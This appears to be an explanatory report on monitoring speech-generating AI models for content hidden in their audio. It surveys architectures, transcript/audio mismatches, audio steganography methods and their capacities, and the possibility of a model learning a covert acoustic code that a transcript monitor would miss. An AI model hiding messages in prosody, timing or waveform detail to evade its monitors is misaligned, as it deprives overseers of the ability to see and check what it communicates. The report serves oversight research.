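# Monitoring speech-generating AI models for information hidden in their audio

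## What can a synthetic voice carry that a transcript leaves out?

Many AI systems now answer in speech, which carries pitch, loudness, pauses and a great deal of fine acoustic detail as well as words. Much of the monitoring of these systems relies on written transcripts, which keep only the words. For example, the sentence "I didn't say she stole the money" has the same transcript whether the voice stresses *I*, which suggests that somebody else accused her, or *money*, which suggests that she stole something else.

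Listeners can usually tell which meaning is intended. In *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) had an actor record sentences of this kind with two or more stress patterns, and asked people to pick the intended meaning from two options. Individual listeners were right 92.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They probably relied on the usual cues for stress, which are pitch, loudness, duration and vowel quality.

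Most of what a transcript leaves out is prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pace of speech. Timing also includes pauses, such as one before the word "money" or an extra fifth of a second before the reply begins. A voice also carries spectral detail, the fine distribution of a sound's energy over frequency and phase. Two recordings can match in words, stress and timing, sound identical to a listener, and still differ in nearly every sample of the waveform. A transcript monitor, which is software or a person checking only the words of a spoken output, receives none of this. Who could use these features depends on which component sets each one.

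### Which component sets the sound

The older way to build a voice agent chains three programs. Speech recognition turns the user's audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (Shih, Raj and colleagues, 2025) describes this cascade as the traditional approach. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, still recommends it to anyone who wants to inspect the text in the middle, since an application can run policy checks on that text and produce speech only from an approved answer. The language model can affect the sound only through the words and punctuation it writes, plus any markup the text-to-speech model accepts, and the text-to-speech model determines the rest.

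*VoxServe* (Kamahori, Kadekodi and colleagues, 2026) describes how current text-to-speech models run. A backbone, built like a text language model, emits codec tokens, whole numbers that each point to an entry in a learned table of sound patterns. The tables belong to a neural codec, a learned compressor that turns audio into tokens and rebuilds audio from them. In Qwen3-TTS, one of the models measured in the paper, each backbone step covers 80 milliseconds of audio, and the codec's decoder converts ten steps at a time into a waveform. In these systems the decoder is the vocoder, the general name for a component that turns a description of sound into a waveform.

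The sampler sits between the backbone and the decoder. The backbone outputs a probability for every possible token, and the sampler uses random numbers to choose one. When the same text is run twice, the stresses, pauses and fine detail usually come out slightly different. The serving software does the sampling, so whoever operates the server controls the random draws, regardless of what the model learned in training.

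The language model in a cascade controls little of the stress pattern, on the evidence of *Knowing What to Stress* by Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues (2026). They gave each of 113 sentences, such as "The manager booked the flight", two contexts that call for stress on different words. A text-only language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the right word in both contexts for 76.1% of the sentences. The best text-to-speech systems, given the context, stressed the right word in both for 3.5%. Some of that gap must be measurement error, because a sentence counted only if an automatic stress detector made four correct judgements about it, and the detector agreed with human listeners only modestly (about as well as they agreed with one another). Comparisons among the text-to-speech results are safer. Supplying context made no clear difference, while marking the word explicitly raised the best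 score to 11.5%. So explicit markup sometimes works, and the voice model's own tendencies determine the stress in most other cases.

A native speech model generates speech directly, often alongside an internal stream of text. Moshi, from the lab Kyutai, is a well-documented example. For each of 12.5 frames a second, it samples one text token and eight audio tokens (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, *Moshi*, 2024). The first audio token retains the linguistic content and the other seven retain acoustic detail, according to *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025). Acoustic tokens generally preserve information such as speaker identity and background noise. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) points out that this information is unrelated to what the speaker means to convey. Each audio token has 2,048 options, according to Shih and colleagues,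 so the eight tokens together carry 1,100 bits a second. That figure covers the entire sound, including the speech content, so a hidden message from the model could use only part of it.

In Moshi, the timing of words comes from the text stream. Padding tokens fill the gaps between words and make up around 65% of the stream in English conversation. Forcing the token that ends a run of padding makes the model start talking immediately. A log of the text stream therefore preserves word timing to within a frame or so, but stripping the padding to get a readable transcript loses it. The audio tokens that follow carry pitch, stress and voice quality. Silence can vary too, because when Moshi is quiet, its audio tokens decode to a nearly silent waveform rather than a fixed value.

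Other native designs differ in what the text-generating part passes to the speech-generating part, and this matters more than whether a model is called native. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a Thinker that writes text and a Talker that predicts codec tokens. The Talker also receives the Thinker's internal representations, long lists of numbers that never appear as text, and uses them to adjust prosody, loudness and emotion to the conversation. Information can therefore reach the audio without passing through the text. The talker in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) works only from the text stream and a short voice sample. It receives each word 240 milliseconds before voicing it, and silence markers in the text set its pauses. The speech decoder in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) similarly works from text and control symbols. A user would take both for native speech models,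 but they are much closer to cascades in how much information can bypass the text.

Some models alternate between text and speech tokens. GLM-4-Voice, for example, generates 13 text tokens, then 26 speech tokens, and repeats the pattern, as *STITCH* (2025) reports. Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models*, note that in such models the audio already generated becomes context for the next piece of text, so a random draw in the audio can change the wording that follows. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) aims to do without text guidance, which would leave an overseer with only a transcript of the finished audio to read. Randomness can also enter at two stages. The model in Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, samples discrete tokens and then shapes random noise into continuous acoustic features,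 so the randomness from the second stage mostly affects the spectral detail.

### The prisoners' problem

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking signal so that nobody notices it. The standard way to think about it comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 imagined two accomplices in separate cells planning an escape by letter. The warden reads every letter and will stop the exchange at the first sign of a secret, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look harmless.

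*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces the prisoners' problem to arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report facts such as the number of missiles but not their location. Each country had to work out what else the other's sensors might secretly transmit. The sensors are arguably a better analogy for a speaking AI than the prisoners are, because a sensor has a legitimate output that its host needs to be able to check.

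For speech, the sender is the model or the software around it, the receiver is another model or a person who listens, and the warden is the monitor. The analogy fails in one respect, because Simmons's warden reads the same letter that the other prisoner receives, while a transcript monitor is like a warden who reads a typed copy and lets the handwritten original through. The prisoners could then hide a message in the handwriting with little skill. Similarly, a scheme for hiding information in audio can be crude by the standards of steganography, and obvious to anyone who analyses the audio, and still get past a transcript monitor.

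Audio that carries a hidden message is called stego audio, and audio without one is called cover audio. The hidden bits are the payload, and capacity is the number of bits that fit, which for speech is most usefully given per second. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a simple method called echo hiding, in which the sender adds a faint echo after half a millisecond to send a 0 or after a full millisecond to send a 1. People usually cannot hear delays that short. If the sender set the delay ten times a second, the capacity would be ten bits a second, and the transcript would not change.

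Most schemes also need a key, a secret that sender and receiver share. *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* (2018) writes the embedding step as

$$\mathrm{Emb}(c, k, m) = s,$$

where $c$ is the cover, $k$ the key, $m$ the message and $s$ the stego audio. The receiver then runs a matching extraction function. By convention the warden knows the method and lacks only the key. The definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), written for text, drops the cover and takes the key, the message and the history of the channel so far. That version suits a speech generator better. The stego audio comes fresh out of the model, so there is no clean original to compare it with, and a detector can only ask whether the audio is typical of what the model produces.

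Information in audio is hidden when a competent listener who has the full recording, but not the key, misses it. Much of what a transcript drops isn't hidden, because anyone who plays the recording can hear the stress on *money*, a sarcastic tone or a sigh. The two kinds of information need different remedies, since a monitor that listens to the audio recovers the sarcasm but may learn nothing about a code hidden in echoes. But the same feature of speech can carry both kinds. For example, two parties could agree that stress on the subject of a sentence means yes and stress on the object means no. Everyone would hear the stress, but other listeners would take it for ordinary emphasis and miss the answer.

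### Four ways undisclosed content gets into the audio

If an auditor finds something in a model's speech that isn't in the transcript, it may be a generation fault, a provider's watermark, a payload planted by someone who controls the software, or a code the model learned.

A fault can add speech that the transcript leaves out, without a key, access to the sampler or a receiver to decode a message. Chou and colleagues found that the text stream of their speech-text models can end while the speech carries on, so the audio can continue after the text log ends. They dealt with this by raising the score of the token that ends the speech.

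A watermark is a hidden mark that someone, usually the provider, deliberately adds to show where audio came from. Adding one requires control of the sampler or the finished waveform, and generally a key, and the provider uses its own detector to decode it. The signal may look just like a smuggled payload, but it serves a different purpose. As a result, Anderson and Petitcolas explain, everyone involved may know that the marks exist, so an attacker succeeds by making a mark useless and gains little by noticing it. Marks can also vary from customer to customer. They repeat a story that Margaret Thatcher, tired of leaked cabinet papers, had word processors encode the user's identity in the spacing between words. Retyping a leaked page would have removed the mark, just as transcribing speech removes a watermark in the audio.

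An operator, a supplier of the voice or an intruder on the server can plant a payload without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. That person shares a key with a listener who has the decoder, then steers the sampler's choices or edits the waveform afterwards. The 2018 text-to-speech scheme is an example. Engineers already adjust sampling for ordinary reasons. Chou and colleagues' speech-only models produced too much silence, so the researchers subtracted 5 from the scores of silence tokens before sampling, which changed the pauses without changing the weights. Someone hiding a message could vary the same adjustment with the message's bits.

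A learned code would be stored in the model's weights. It requires a reliable link between something the model represents internally and something in its sound, and a listener with the same link, such as a second copy of the model or one trained alongside it. This shared convention serves as the key. The weights can make a token more likely but cannot choose it, because the model does not control the sampler, whose random draws add noise to the message. To send a bit reliably, the model therefore has to skew the probabilities or repeat the signal. Both tend to leave a statistical trace that someone hiding a message by controlling the sampler can in principle avoid.

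The architecture limits this last possibility a good deal. In a strict cascade, a code learned by the language model has to go through the text, and the text-to-speech model receives little besides that text, so it has little other information to encode. The Qwen design leaves more room for a learned acoustic code because the Thinker's representations reach the Talker without passing through words, but this isn't evidence that such a code exists. *Steganography in Game Actions* (2024) comes fairly close to a working example, with agents that encode a message in the sequence of actions they take during a task, for an observer to decode. But the researchers designed the agents to do this, so it remains unclear whether a model would ever develop such a code without being designed to.

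Results about hidden data from one origin transfer poorly to the others. When researchers write the encoder, hold the key and set the random draws, they measure what an operator or an intruder could do. For a model acting alone, the same figure is closer to an upper bound than an estimate. Finding no learned code in a model's weights doesn't rule out that the server running the model hides data in the audio. A detector that correctly flags a recording as carrying hidden data may have found the provider's watermark.

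## Does the transcript record what the listener heard?

Before looking for hidden codes, an overseer needs to know whether the transcript has the words right. Transcripts sometimes contain errors, and the likely ones depend on whether the speaking model supplied the transcript along with the audio or separate speech recognition software produced it from a recording.

### Two sources of transcripts

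OpenAI's Realtime API, which connects applications to its speech models, returns audio and a transcript by default. The reference documentation, *Realtime*, calls the transcript a "model-generated transcription of audio output". The text arrives in fragments as the model generates its reply, and a final event gives the full text. The server also sends that event if the reply is interrupted or cancelled, so receiving it doesn't prove that the transcript is complete. A closing record gives the reply's text and status but omits the raw audio, so an application that saves only these records has no audio to check the transcript against.

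OpenAI's description doesn't specify how the model produces the transcript. It could be transcribed from the finished audio, or it could be the internal text that guides the speech in many native speech models. In the second case, the transcript would record what the model was about to say, which may differ from what the listener heard.

One bug report about an older model suggests that the transcript is the text guiding the speech, rather than a transcription of the audio. In *Gpt-realtime 1.5*, a developer describes having the model read out the code 100007 over a telephone-quality connection. The transcript had all six digits, but the voice said "10007". Speech recognition software would probably have written five digits, although it might have corrected the code if it knew it from context. A caller who wrote the number down would have the wrong code, and the log wouldn't show the error.

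Independent transcription starts from the audio, so it doesn't rely on text from the system being monitored. This matters most if someone who controls that system wants the log to look harmless. But speech recognisers make mistakes too. OpenAI's Realtime models take in the user's voice directly, while a separate recognition model transcribes it. OpenAI tells developers to treat that transcript as "a rough guide". The same caution applies when a recogniser transcribes the model's voice.

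Another method, which OpenAI calls out-of-band transcription, runs the same realtime model a second time with instructions to transcribe the user's turn. An overseer could try this on the model's own speech, but the transcript would be less independent than one from an unrelated speech recogniser.

The recording also has to contain the right audio, because what the server generates can differ from what the listener hears. LiveKit, whose software connects applications to voice models, describes how this can happen with GPT-Live, a newer OpenAI model that listens and speaks at the same time. If a user interrupts, the application can stop playing the audio, but the model's context keeps the whole turn, so the model may later refer to something the user never heard. Delivery can also change the timing of the audio. OpenAI explains that when packets arrive late, the connection can stretch the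 audio slightly and then speed it up to catch up. A recording from the user's device is therefore better evidence of what the user heard than one from the server, which better shows what the model produced.

### The gpt-realtime-2 report

*Bug Report* (2026), a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes a more serious mismatch. In an online survey, gpt-realtime-2 was helping participants choose device-protection plans. After one participant said they lived in Germany, the model correctly listed six plans for EU customers and began another sentence. The logged transcript ends at that sentence's first word, "I", but the audio continued for several more seconds. The voice offered to cancel the participant's subscription and gave an expiry date of 7/21, which had no basis in the conversation.

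Someone reading the log would see a normal answer that broke off early. The developer received no warning or error signal, and says the problem occurred two or three times in about two weeks of testing. The post doesn't give the number of conversations, so the rate can't be calculated. It quotes the spoken words but doesn't explain how the developer captured them.

This is one developer's account of a new product. The log dates from 1 June 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced the model. The developer used it through Azure, where Microsoft offered it as a public preview and advised against using it in production. In the post, the developer asks OpenAI seven questions, including whether this behaviour is known and whether the transcript or the audio is the authoritative output. The thread contains no reply from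 OpenAI. The announcement of the model's successor, OpenAI's *New Realtime models on the API*, lists better handling of letters and digits, silence, noise and interruptions, but doesn't mention transcripts. It is unclear whether anyone has fixed the fault.

The cause is also unclear. The model's text may have ended while its speech continued, as Chou and colleagues found in their research models. A fault in Azure's service or the developer's logging code could have left the same record. The post doesn't report the reply's status field, which might have helped narrow down the cause. Nothing in the account suggests a hidden message, since anyone listening would have heard the offer to cancel. But a monitor that read only the transcript would have missed a whole sentence of speech.

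Other developers have described mismatches in both directions. The forum thread *Realtime Transcription Mismatch and gpt 4o transcribe latest* reports phrases in the audio that were missing from the transcript, and the reverse. In an older thread, *Does anyone have the same issue?*, developers complained that the audio ended before its text did. People post on a support forum because something has gone wrong, so these accounts are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

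### When the text is right and the speech is wrong

Tan and colleagues tested two models that alternate between text and speech tokens, Step-Audio-2-mini and Baichuan-Audio. They gave each model the same spoken questions in two modes, one where it answered only in text and one where it answered aloud. When the model answered aloud, the researchers extracted the internal text it generated while producing the speech. They call the difference in accuracy between this internal text and the text-only answers the output-mode gap.

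On Spoken-MQA, a set of 1,402 spoken mathematics questions, Step-Audio-2-mini got 75.3% right in text-only mode, but its internal text got only 32.5% right when it also had to speak. On a different set of questions, asking for explicit reasoning widened the gap between the two modes from 8.2 to 19.0 percentage points.

The output-mode gap compares two texts from separate runs, and neither is a record of the sound. It therefore doesn't show that the model writes one thing and says another, because the gap could be just as large if the speech matched the internal text perfectly. The gap does mean that a safety evaluation that runs a speech model in text-only mode may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when it speaks.

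The researchers also transcribed the spoken answers with Whisper, a speech recognition model, and scored the transcripts in the same way as the internal text. They did this before and after applying a training method designed to improve the internal text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Spoken-MQA.

| Model | Text-only answer | Internal text while speaking | Transcribed speech |
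|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 75.3 | 32.5 | 28.7 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, after training | 75.2 | 58.9 | 36.2 |
| Baichuan-Audio | 66.3 | 53.9 | 50.1 |
| Baichuan-Audio, after training | 69.5 | 60.1 | 53.1 |

Before training, the transcribed speech scored about four points below the internal text in both models, and recognition errors could account for much of that gap. After training, the gap in Step-Audio-2-mini grew to nearly 23 points, so for at least 319 of the 1,402 questions the internal text had the right answer and the transcribed speech did not. The recogniser was the same throughout, so its errors probably don't explain most of the increase. The speech may have been garbled, cut short or simply wrong, and accuracy scores can't distinguish these.

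The training method uses the model's text-only mode as a teacher, and in one variant the teacher also influenced how likely the model was to produce audio tokens. That variant's internal text scored 60.7%, the highest of any version on this benchmark, while its transcribed speech fell to 11.2%. A developer who checked only the text would have picked the version with the worst speech. Developers who train a model against a monitor that reads its internal text could run into the same problem, because better text doesn't guarantee that the speech will improve too.

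### How transcription changes safety judgements

Independent transcripts avoid this problem, but a few recognition errors may matter a great deal to a safety monitor. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) made 24,000 unsafe variants of 100 harmless dialogues. For each variant, GPT-4o rewrote one turn to include something harmful, such as harassment, deception or a threat of violence, at one of five severity levels. A text-to-speech model then voiced the new turn. AI judges rated the safety of each dialogue from 0 to 1.

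The study measures a judge's sensitivity as the average fall in its score when a dialogue becomes unsafe, using the severity level with the smallest fall. A sensitivity of 0.4 therefore means that the average score fell by at least 0.4 at every level, not that the judge caught 40% of unsafe dialogues.

Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only judge, had a sensitivity of 0.457 with the original script but only 0.282 with transcripts from Whisper-Large, even though Whisper got fewer than 2% of the words wrong in the unsafe turns. The judge still put the severity levels in nearly the right order. But the scores of safe and unsafe dialogues were closer together, so a monitor that flags everything below a fixed score would probably miss more unsafe dialogues.

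Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the evidence of harm is often in a few words, so a small error can remove it. This is plausible but probably incomplete, because the judge's sensitivity was about the same (0.288) with transcripts from the smaller Whisper-Base, even though that model made more than twice as many word errors in the unsafe turns. Ivry and Watanabe also point out that an average error rate doesn't show which words were wrong or whether the transcript altered the structure of the turns. Such changes may explain part of the fall.

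Giving the judge the audio as well had mixed results. For Qwen2-Audio, adding audio to the original script raised its score for ordering severity levels from 0.667 to 0.800, where 1 means every pair of levels is in the right order. Its sensitivity barely changed. Audio Flamingo 3 had a sensitivity of about 0.28 from the script, with or without the audio, and 0.154 from audio alone. MERaLiON was most sensitive with audio alone but ordered severity best from the script. Audio helped more consistently within particular categories of harm. Judges given both audio and text ordered severity better than those given text alone in seven of the eight categories, including hate and deception.

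To test whether the judges used prosody or only the words, the researchers reversed the audio in 160-millisecond pieces. This makes the words unintelligible but preserves their duration and the rise and fall in loudness. Some effects on the judges' scores remained, so the judges were responding to more than the words. These effects were small and mostly negative, which suggests that noticing prosody did not make the judges better at the task.

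These three audio judges have between 7 and 10 billion parameters, and stronger models may combine sound and text better. The harmful content in the test was in the words from the start, so the study measures how well a judge recovers harm that a perfect transcript would contain. It provides much less evidence about how well a judge detects harm that exists only in the delivery.

### What a second transcript repairs

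Independent transcription would probably have caught the sentence missing from the transcript in the gpt-realtime-2 case, since it was spoken in ordinary English. It can also reveal many dropped digits and spoken answers that contradict the internal text. Comparing the two transcripts is more useful than replacing one with the other, because where they disagree, a person can listen to the recording and work out whether the model or the recogniser made the mistake. This requires saved audio, and GPT-Live sessions, for example, are not stored by default.

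Errors that affect both transcripts are harder to catch. If the model speaks the wrong digit and the recogniser fills in the expected one, the transcripts will match and hide the error. Agreement between transcripts is therefore weaker evidence when the important content is a name, a number or a single threatening word. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* recommends transcript checks for monitoring conversations, but tells developers to "use the audio itself to check the wording" when an application must deliver a legal disclosure.

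Better speech recognition can't preserve information that the transcript has no way to represent. LiveKit notes that GPT-Live's audio can include sounds such as laughter, which the model doesn't transcribe. A fuller transcript could label a laugh, mark a stressed word or give the length of a pause. GPT-Live already attaches start and end times to its fragments of text, but OpenAI describes these times as approximate, and they don't mark exact word boundaries. But each label would preserve only the feature its designer chose, at the precision the designer allowed, so most of the spectral detail would still be lost.

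GPT-Live's context contains audio tokens that OpenAI says don't appear in the transcript, so the missing information can also influence the model's later replies. The same is true of models that alternate between text and speech tokens.

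## How much hidden information can prosody, timing and spectral detail hold?

Pauses and stress can carry roughly one hidden bit a second, while changes to the fine detail of the waveform can carry thousands. Even the lower rate is enough to send a yes-or-no answer, which takes one bit, or a four-digit code, which takes about 13.

### Counting the bits in a pause

Suppose a sender can adjust $n$ events a second, such as pauses, and each event has $k$ settings that are equally likely and that the receiver can reliably tell apart. Each event then picks out one of $k$ possibilities, which is worth $\log_2 k$ bits, so the capacity in bits per second is

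$$C = n \log_2 k.$$

A voice speaking 150 words a minute, with a usable pause every five words, pauses 30 times a minute. If each pause is either short or long, the pauses can carry 30 bits a minute, and with four possible lengths they can carry 60. A four-digit code is one of 10,000 possibilities, or 13.3 bits, so sending it would take about 27 seconds with two pause lengths and 13 seconds with four.

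Capacity depends more on the number of events than on the number of settings for each. Twice as many pauses would double the capacity, but going from four possible lengths to eight would raise it by only half, from two bits per pause to three. Stress is therefore a poorer channel than pauses. A voice that speaks in 12-word sentences, and can stress either of two words in each, sends one bit per sentence, or only 12.5 bits a minute.

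All of this assumes the receiver never makes a mistake, but noise limits how many settings it can tell apart. Suppose pauses of 200 to 600 milliseconds sound natural. If delivery and measurement can shift a pause's measured length by up to 50 milliseconds in either direction, the settings have to be about 100 milliseconds apart, which leaves room for five. If the shift can reach 100 milliseconds, only three fit.

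Some errors will get through anyway, and correcting them uses up capacity. When a receiver misreads a two-way signal with probability $p$, each signal carries at most

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. An error rate of 10% leaves 0.53 bits per pause, and the four-digit code then takes 50 seconds instead of 27. At the 92.6% accuracy of Yosha and colleagues' listeners, a stress code read by ear would carry about 0.62 bits per sentence, provided both kinds of error were equally common. A cascade would add many more errors, since explicit markup often fails to move the stress.

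The voice's natural variation can cause errors in a code stored in the model's weights, because the sampler's random choices add noise, but it causes none for an operator who sets the pauses directly. If someone monitors the timing and not just the transcript, the sender also has to imitate this variation. A voice that normally makes 80% of its pauses short would look odd if half of them were long, and keeping to the usual proportions cuts the capacity to 0.72 bits per pause.

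### Timing channels that researchers have built

*A Revised Taxonomy of Steganography Embedding Patterns* (2021) classes a pause code as interval modulation, in which the sender changes the gaps between events. A sender can also change the overall rate of events or make a single event happen at an agreed moment. In speech, these would correspond to the speaking pace and the delay before a reply.

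The closest measured equivalent of the pause code has a similar rate. In *Understanding Information Hiding in iOS*, Caviglione and Mazurczyk (2014) sent data from an iPhone by feeding Siri a pattern of speech and silence. Siri sent the encrypted audio to Apple's servers, and an eavesdropper on the network could read the pattern from the packet sizes. The shortest units that worked were one second of speech and two seconds of silence.

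Caviglione and Mazurczyk give the rate as about 0.5 bytes (four bits) a second, but units that long can't carry data that fast. They also say that a 16-digit card number takes about two minutes to send, which is roughly half a bit a second if each digit takes four bits, so "bytes" is probably a slip for "bits".

Timing channels in internet telephone calls are slow too. *VoIP Steganography and Its Detection* (Mazurczyk, 2012), a survey, describes one scheme that marked calls by changing the gaps between packets, at about 0.3 bits a second. Another interfered with a wireless network and sent one bit every 2.5 seconds. Both schemes change when packets arrive, but a phone normally holds packets briefly in a buffer to even out the gaps, so a recording of what the listener heard would contain little or no trace of the message.

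One telephone method is much faster because it puts the hidden data inside voice packets and uses delay only to conceal it. Mazurczyk (2011), in *Lost Audio Packets Steganography*, replaced the contents of some packets with hidden data and delayed them long enough that an ordinary phone would discard them. The accomplice's phone kept them and read the data. With G.711, a common telephone codec, each packet holds 1,280 bits and a call sends 50 packets a second, so using one packet in a hundred should give at most 640 bits a second. The measured rate was 591 bits a second, and a checksum in each packet probably accounts for most of the difference.

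Call quality fell as more data was hidden. The software-estimated score dropped from 4.02 at 84 bits a second to 3.34 at 2,872, on a scale where 3 is fair. The smaller packets of Speex, a low-rate codec running at 8 kilobits a second, held only 3 to 89 bits a second at the same loss rates. These tests ran on a local network with no other losses, and a real connection would leave less room for hidden data.

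Data can also be hidden in the silent parts of calls. *SkyDe* (2013), which describes a way to replace Skype's silent packets with secret data, reports that typical internet calls are silent for 35% to 70% of the time in each direction. According to *YouSkyde* (2016), this method can carry up to 1,800 bits a second with almost no distortion. Replacing packets requires control of the network software, which a speech model doesn't normally have. The hidden data is also never turned into sound, so an overseer who keeps only the decoded audio will miss it.

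*DuraMark* (2026) is a closer example for synthetic speech. It is a watermark that encodes bits in syllable lengths. Its text-to-speech model first gives a probability for each possible duration, counted in whole units, and then generates sound to fit the chosen one. An even duration means 0 and an odd duration means 1. If the sampled duration matches the bit, the system keeps it. Otherwise it adds or subtracts one unit, whichever gives the more probable duration.

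About half the syllables should therefore change, each by the smallest possible step. English has roughly one and a half syllables per word, so speech at 150 words a minute would carry just under four bits a second before any error correction. The four-digit code would take less than four seconds to send. The receiver would have to measure durations accurately, since an error of one unit flips the bit.

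A sender can also change the length of pauses by amounts too small to hear. *A Two Intermediates Audio Steganography Technique* (2012) describes shortening the silences in a finished recording by small amounts that represent the data. At 16,000 samples a second, shortening a pause by 0 to 255 samples would encode eight bits and remove less than 16 milliseconds. Thirty such pauses a minute would carry four bits a second, eight times the rate of the short-or-long code. But the receiver would need timing that is exact to the sample, so a connection that stretches the audio when packets arrive late, as OpenAI's can, would destroy the message.

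The capacity of pitch to hold hidden data is less well measured. Mazurczyk's survey includes a scheme that hides data in pitch delay, a mobile-phone codec's number for how often the voice's vibration repeats. Its designer used the hidden data to restore high frequencies that the telephone band cuts off. The survey gives no data rate for the scheme, and small changes to a codec's pitch value are a different channel from a melody that a listener could follow.

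### How much prosody ordinarily conveys

Prosody also carries information that nobody is hiding. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated how much the sound of a sentence reveals about three features: whether it is sarcastic, what emotion it expresses and whether it is a question. They measured this as mutual information,

$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

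where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the feature $Y$ beforehand and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains after hearing the audio $A$. They made the same calculation for the text and took the difference between the two results as the contribution of prosody.

To estimate the remaining uncertainty, the researchers trained classifiers to predict each feature and recorded the probability each one assigned to the correct answer. The text classifiers were based on GPT-2, an early language model, and the audio classifiers on the speech models Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. Each classifier received one sentence at a time.

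In 690 lines from television comedies, half of them sarcastic, the audio conveyed roughly 0.22 bits per sentence about sarcasm and the text roughly 0.02. In podcast sentences, the audio conveyed 0.46 bits more than the text about emotion, which was classified into ten categories. In both cases, the audio conveyed more than ten times as much as the text. It conveyed only 2.4 times as much about whether a sentence was a question, because English word order often indicates this, but prosody still added 0.38 bits, more than it did for sarcasm.

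The gaps may be overestimated. GPT-2 is a weak text model by current standards, and a stronger one would probably extract more information from the words, as would a classifier that could read the preceding conversation. The subtraction also counts everything useful in the audio that isn't in the text as prosody, possibly including laughter.

Yadavalli and colleagues measured ordinary meaning, not covert capacity. By their measure, a feature with two possible answers can never yield more than one bit per sentence, however much the voice varies. A sender and receiver who cooperate don't have this limit, because they can agree on a meaning for any difference the receiver can detect, even one that means nothing to anyone else. The 0.46 bits about emotion are also not spare room for a message, because a sender who chose the emotion to suit the hidden bits might deliver bad news in a cheerful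 voice.

### Hiding data in the waveform

Speech has only a few syllables a second, but a 16-kilohertz recording has 16,000 samples a second. Least-significant-bit hiding can store one hidden bit in each sample, or 16,000 bits a second. A recording typically stores each sample as a 16-digit binary number, and changing the last digit alters the value by one step out of 65,536. Someone with access to the finished file can overwrite these last digits with a message, and listeners usually won't notice.

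A tool in Mazurczyk's survey sent about 8,000 hidden bits a second through G.711 calls, or about one for each of the 8,000 audio samples a second in telephone audio. The loss of quality varied a good deal between systems. One system lowered speech quality by 0.3 points on the five-point scale at 800 bits a second and by a full point at 2,600. Another reached about 7,500 bits a second with a loss of less than half a point, by hiding more in the uneven parts of the speech and less in the smooth parts.

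A speech model could hardly use this method by itself, because its decoder sets the individual samples. Whoever handles the waveform afterwards could hide information in the samples' last digits, but any process that recalculates the samples is likely to scramble those digits.

Echo hiding is slower, since each bit needs a longer stretch of audio. Mazurczyk reports about 20 bits a second with good voice quality. Spread-spectrum hiding, which adds a faint, noise-like pattern across many frequencies, reached the same rate. A receiver who knows the pattern compares it with a long stretch of the recording, so that the matches add up while the speech averages out. The long comparison makes the pattern hard to destroy but keeps the rate low.

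Phase coding works because the ear is not very sensitive to phase, the position of each frequency component in its cycle. The sender shifts the phase of some components to represent the data. One version in the survey carried 12.5 bits a second with almost no loss of quality. Abrupt jumps in phase can reveal the method to anyone who analyses the signal.

Codec-parameter hiding embeds information while speech is being compressed. Telephone codecs describe each short piece of speech partly by choosing entries from a table. The sender can divide the table into two halves, one for 0 and one for 1, so that each entry's closest match is in the opposite half. The codec can then encode either bit using the entry it would normally have chosen or that entry's closest match. Mazurczyk reports that one such scheme carried 100 bits a second with a slight loss of quality, and that a related one reached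 2,000.

*A novel method of speech information hiding based on 3D-Magic Matrix* (2018) reports hiding 200 bits a second in a telephone codec's output, or six bits in every 30-millisecond frame. That is about 3% of the codec's 6,300 bits a second. Neural codecs also choose from tables, so a similar approach could work there. Someone who controls the sampler could use the message to choose among tokens that the model might have produced anyway.

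Researchers have also hidden whole spoken messages. A 2007 system described in Mazurczyk's survey put a compressed voice stream of 8,000 bits a second inside an ordinary internet call. In *Hide and Speak*, Adi, Raj and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to hide speech and fitted several messages into one recording. Listeners didn't notice the changes, and the recovered speech was highly intelligible.

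Some of the highest reported rates come from more recent neural methods. *FGAS* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) hid between 0.1 and 1 bit in each sample of 16-kilohertz audio, which is 1,600 to 16,000 bits a second. The program searches for a tiny change to the waveform that a decoding network will turn into the message. At the lowest rate, the receiver recovered 99.99% of the bits from clean audio. On speech, the signal's peak was about 108 decibels above the added change, which should make the change inaudible.

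This result is hard to apply to a speaking agent because the receiver needs a copy of the original audio to subtract from the altered version before decoding. A live reply from a speech model has no published original, so the receiver would have to obtain one separately, perhaps by running the same model with the same random numbers. The basic method also adjusts each one-second clip 2,000 times, which could be too slow for conversation.

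### What a larger payload costs

Watermarks are useful reference points because their designers publish payload sizes and test whether the marks survive ordinary handling. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives complete message sizes of 16 bits for AudioSeal, 32 for WavMark and 32 or 40 for SilentCipher, all of which use neural networks. The rate depends on how much audio each message occupies. WavMark can put up to 32 bits in each second, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026). One AudioSeal message in a ten-second clip carries 1.6 bits a second.

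These payloads are small mostly because the marks carry identifiers, which need few bits, and because their designers want them to be inaudible and to survive compression. In tests by Yang and colleagues on 1,905 speech clips, AudioSeal scored 4.45 and WavMark 4.12 on PESQ, a software estimate of speech quality with a maximum of 4.64. The receiver recovered every message exactly.

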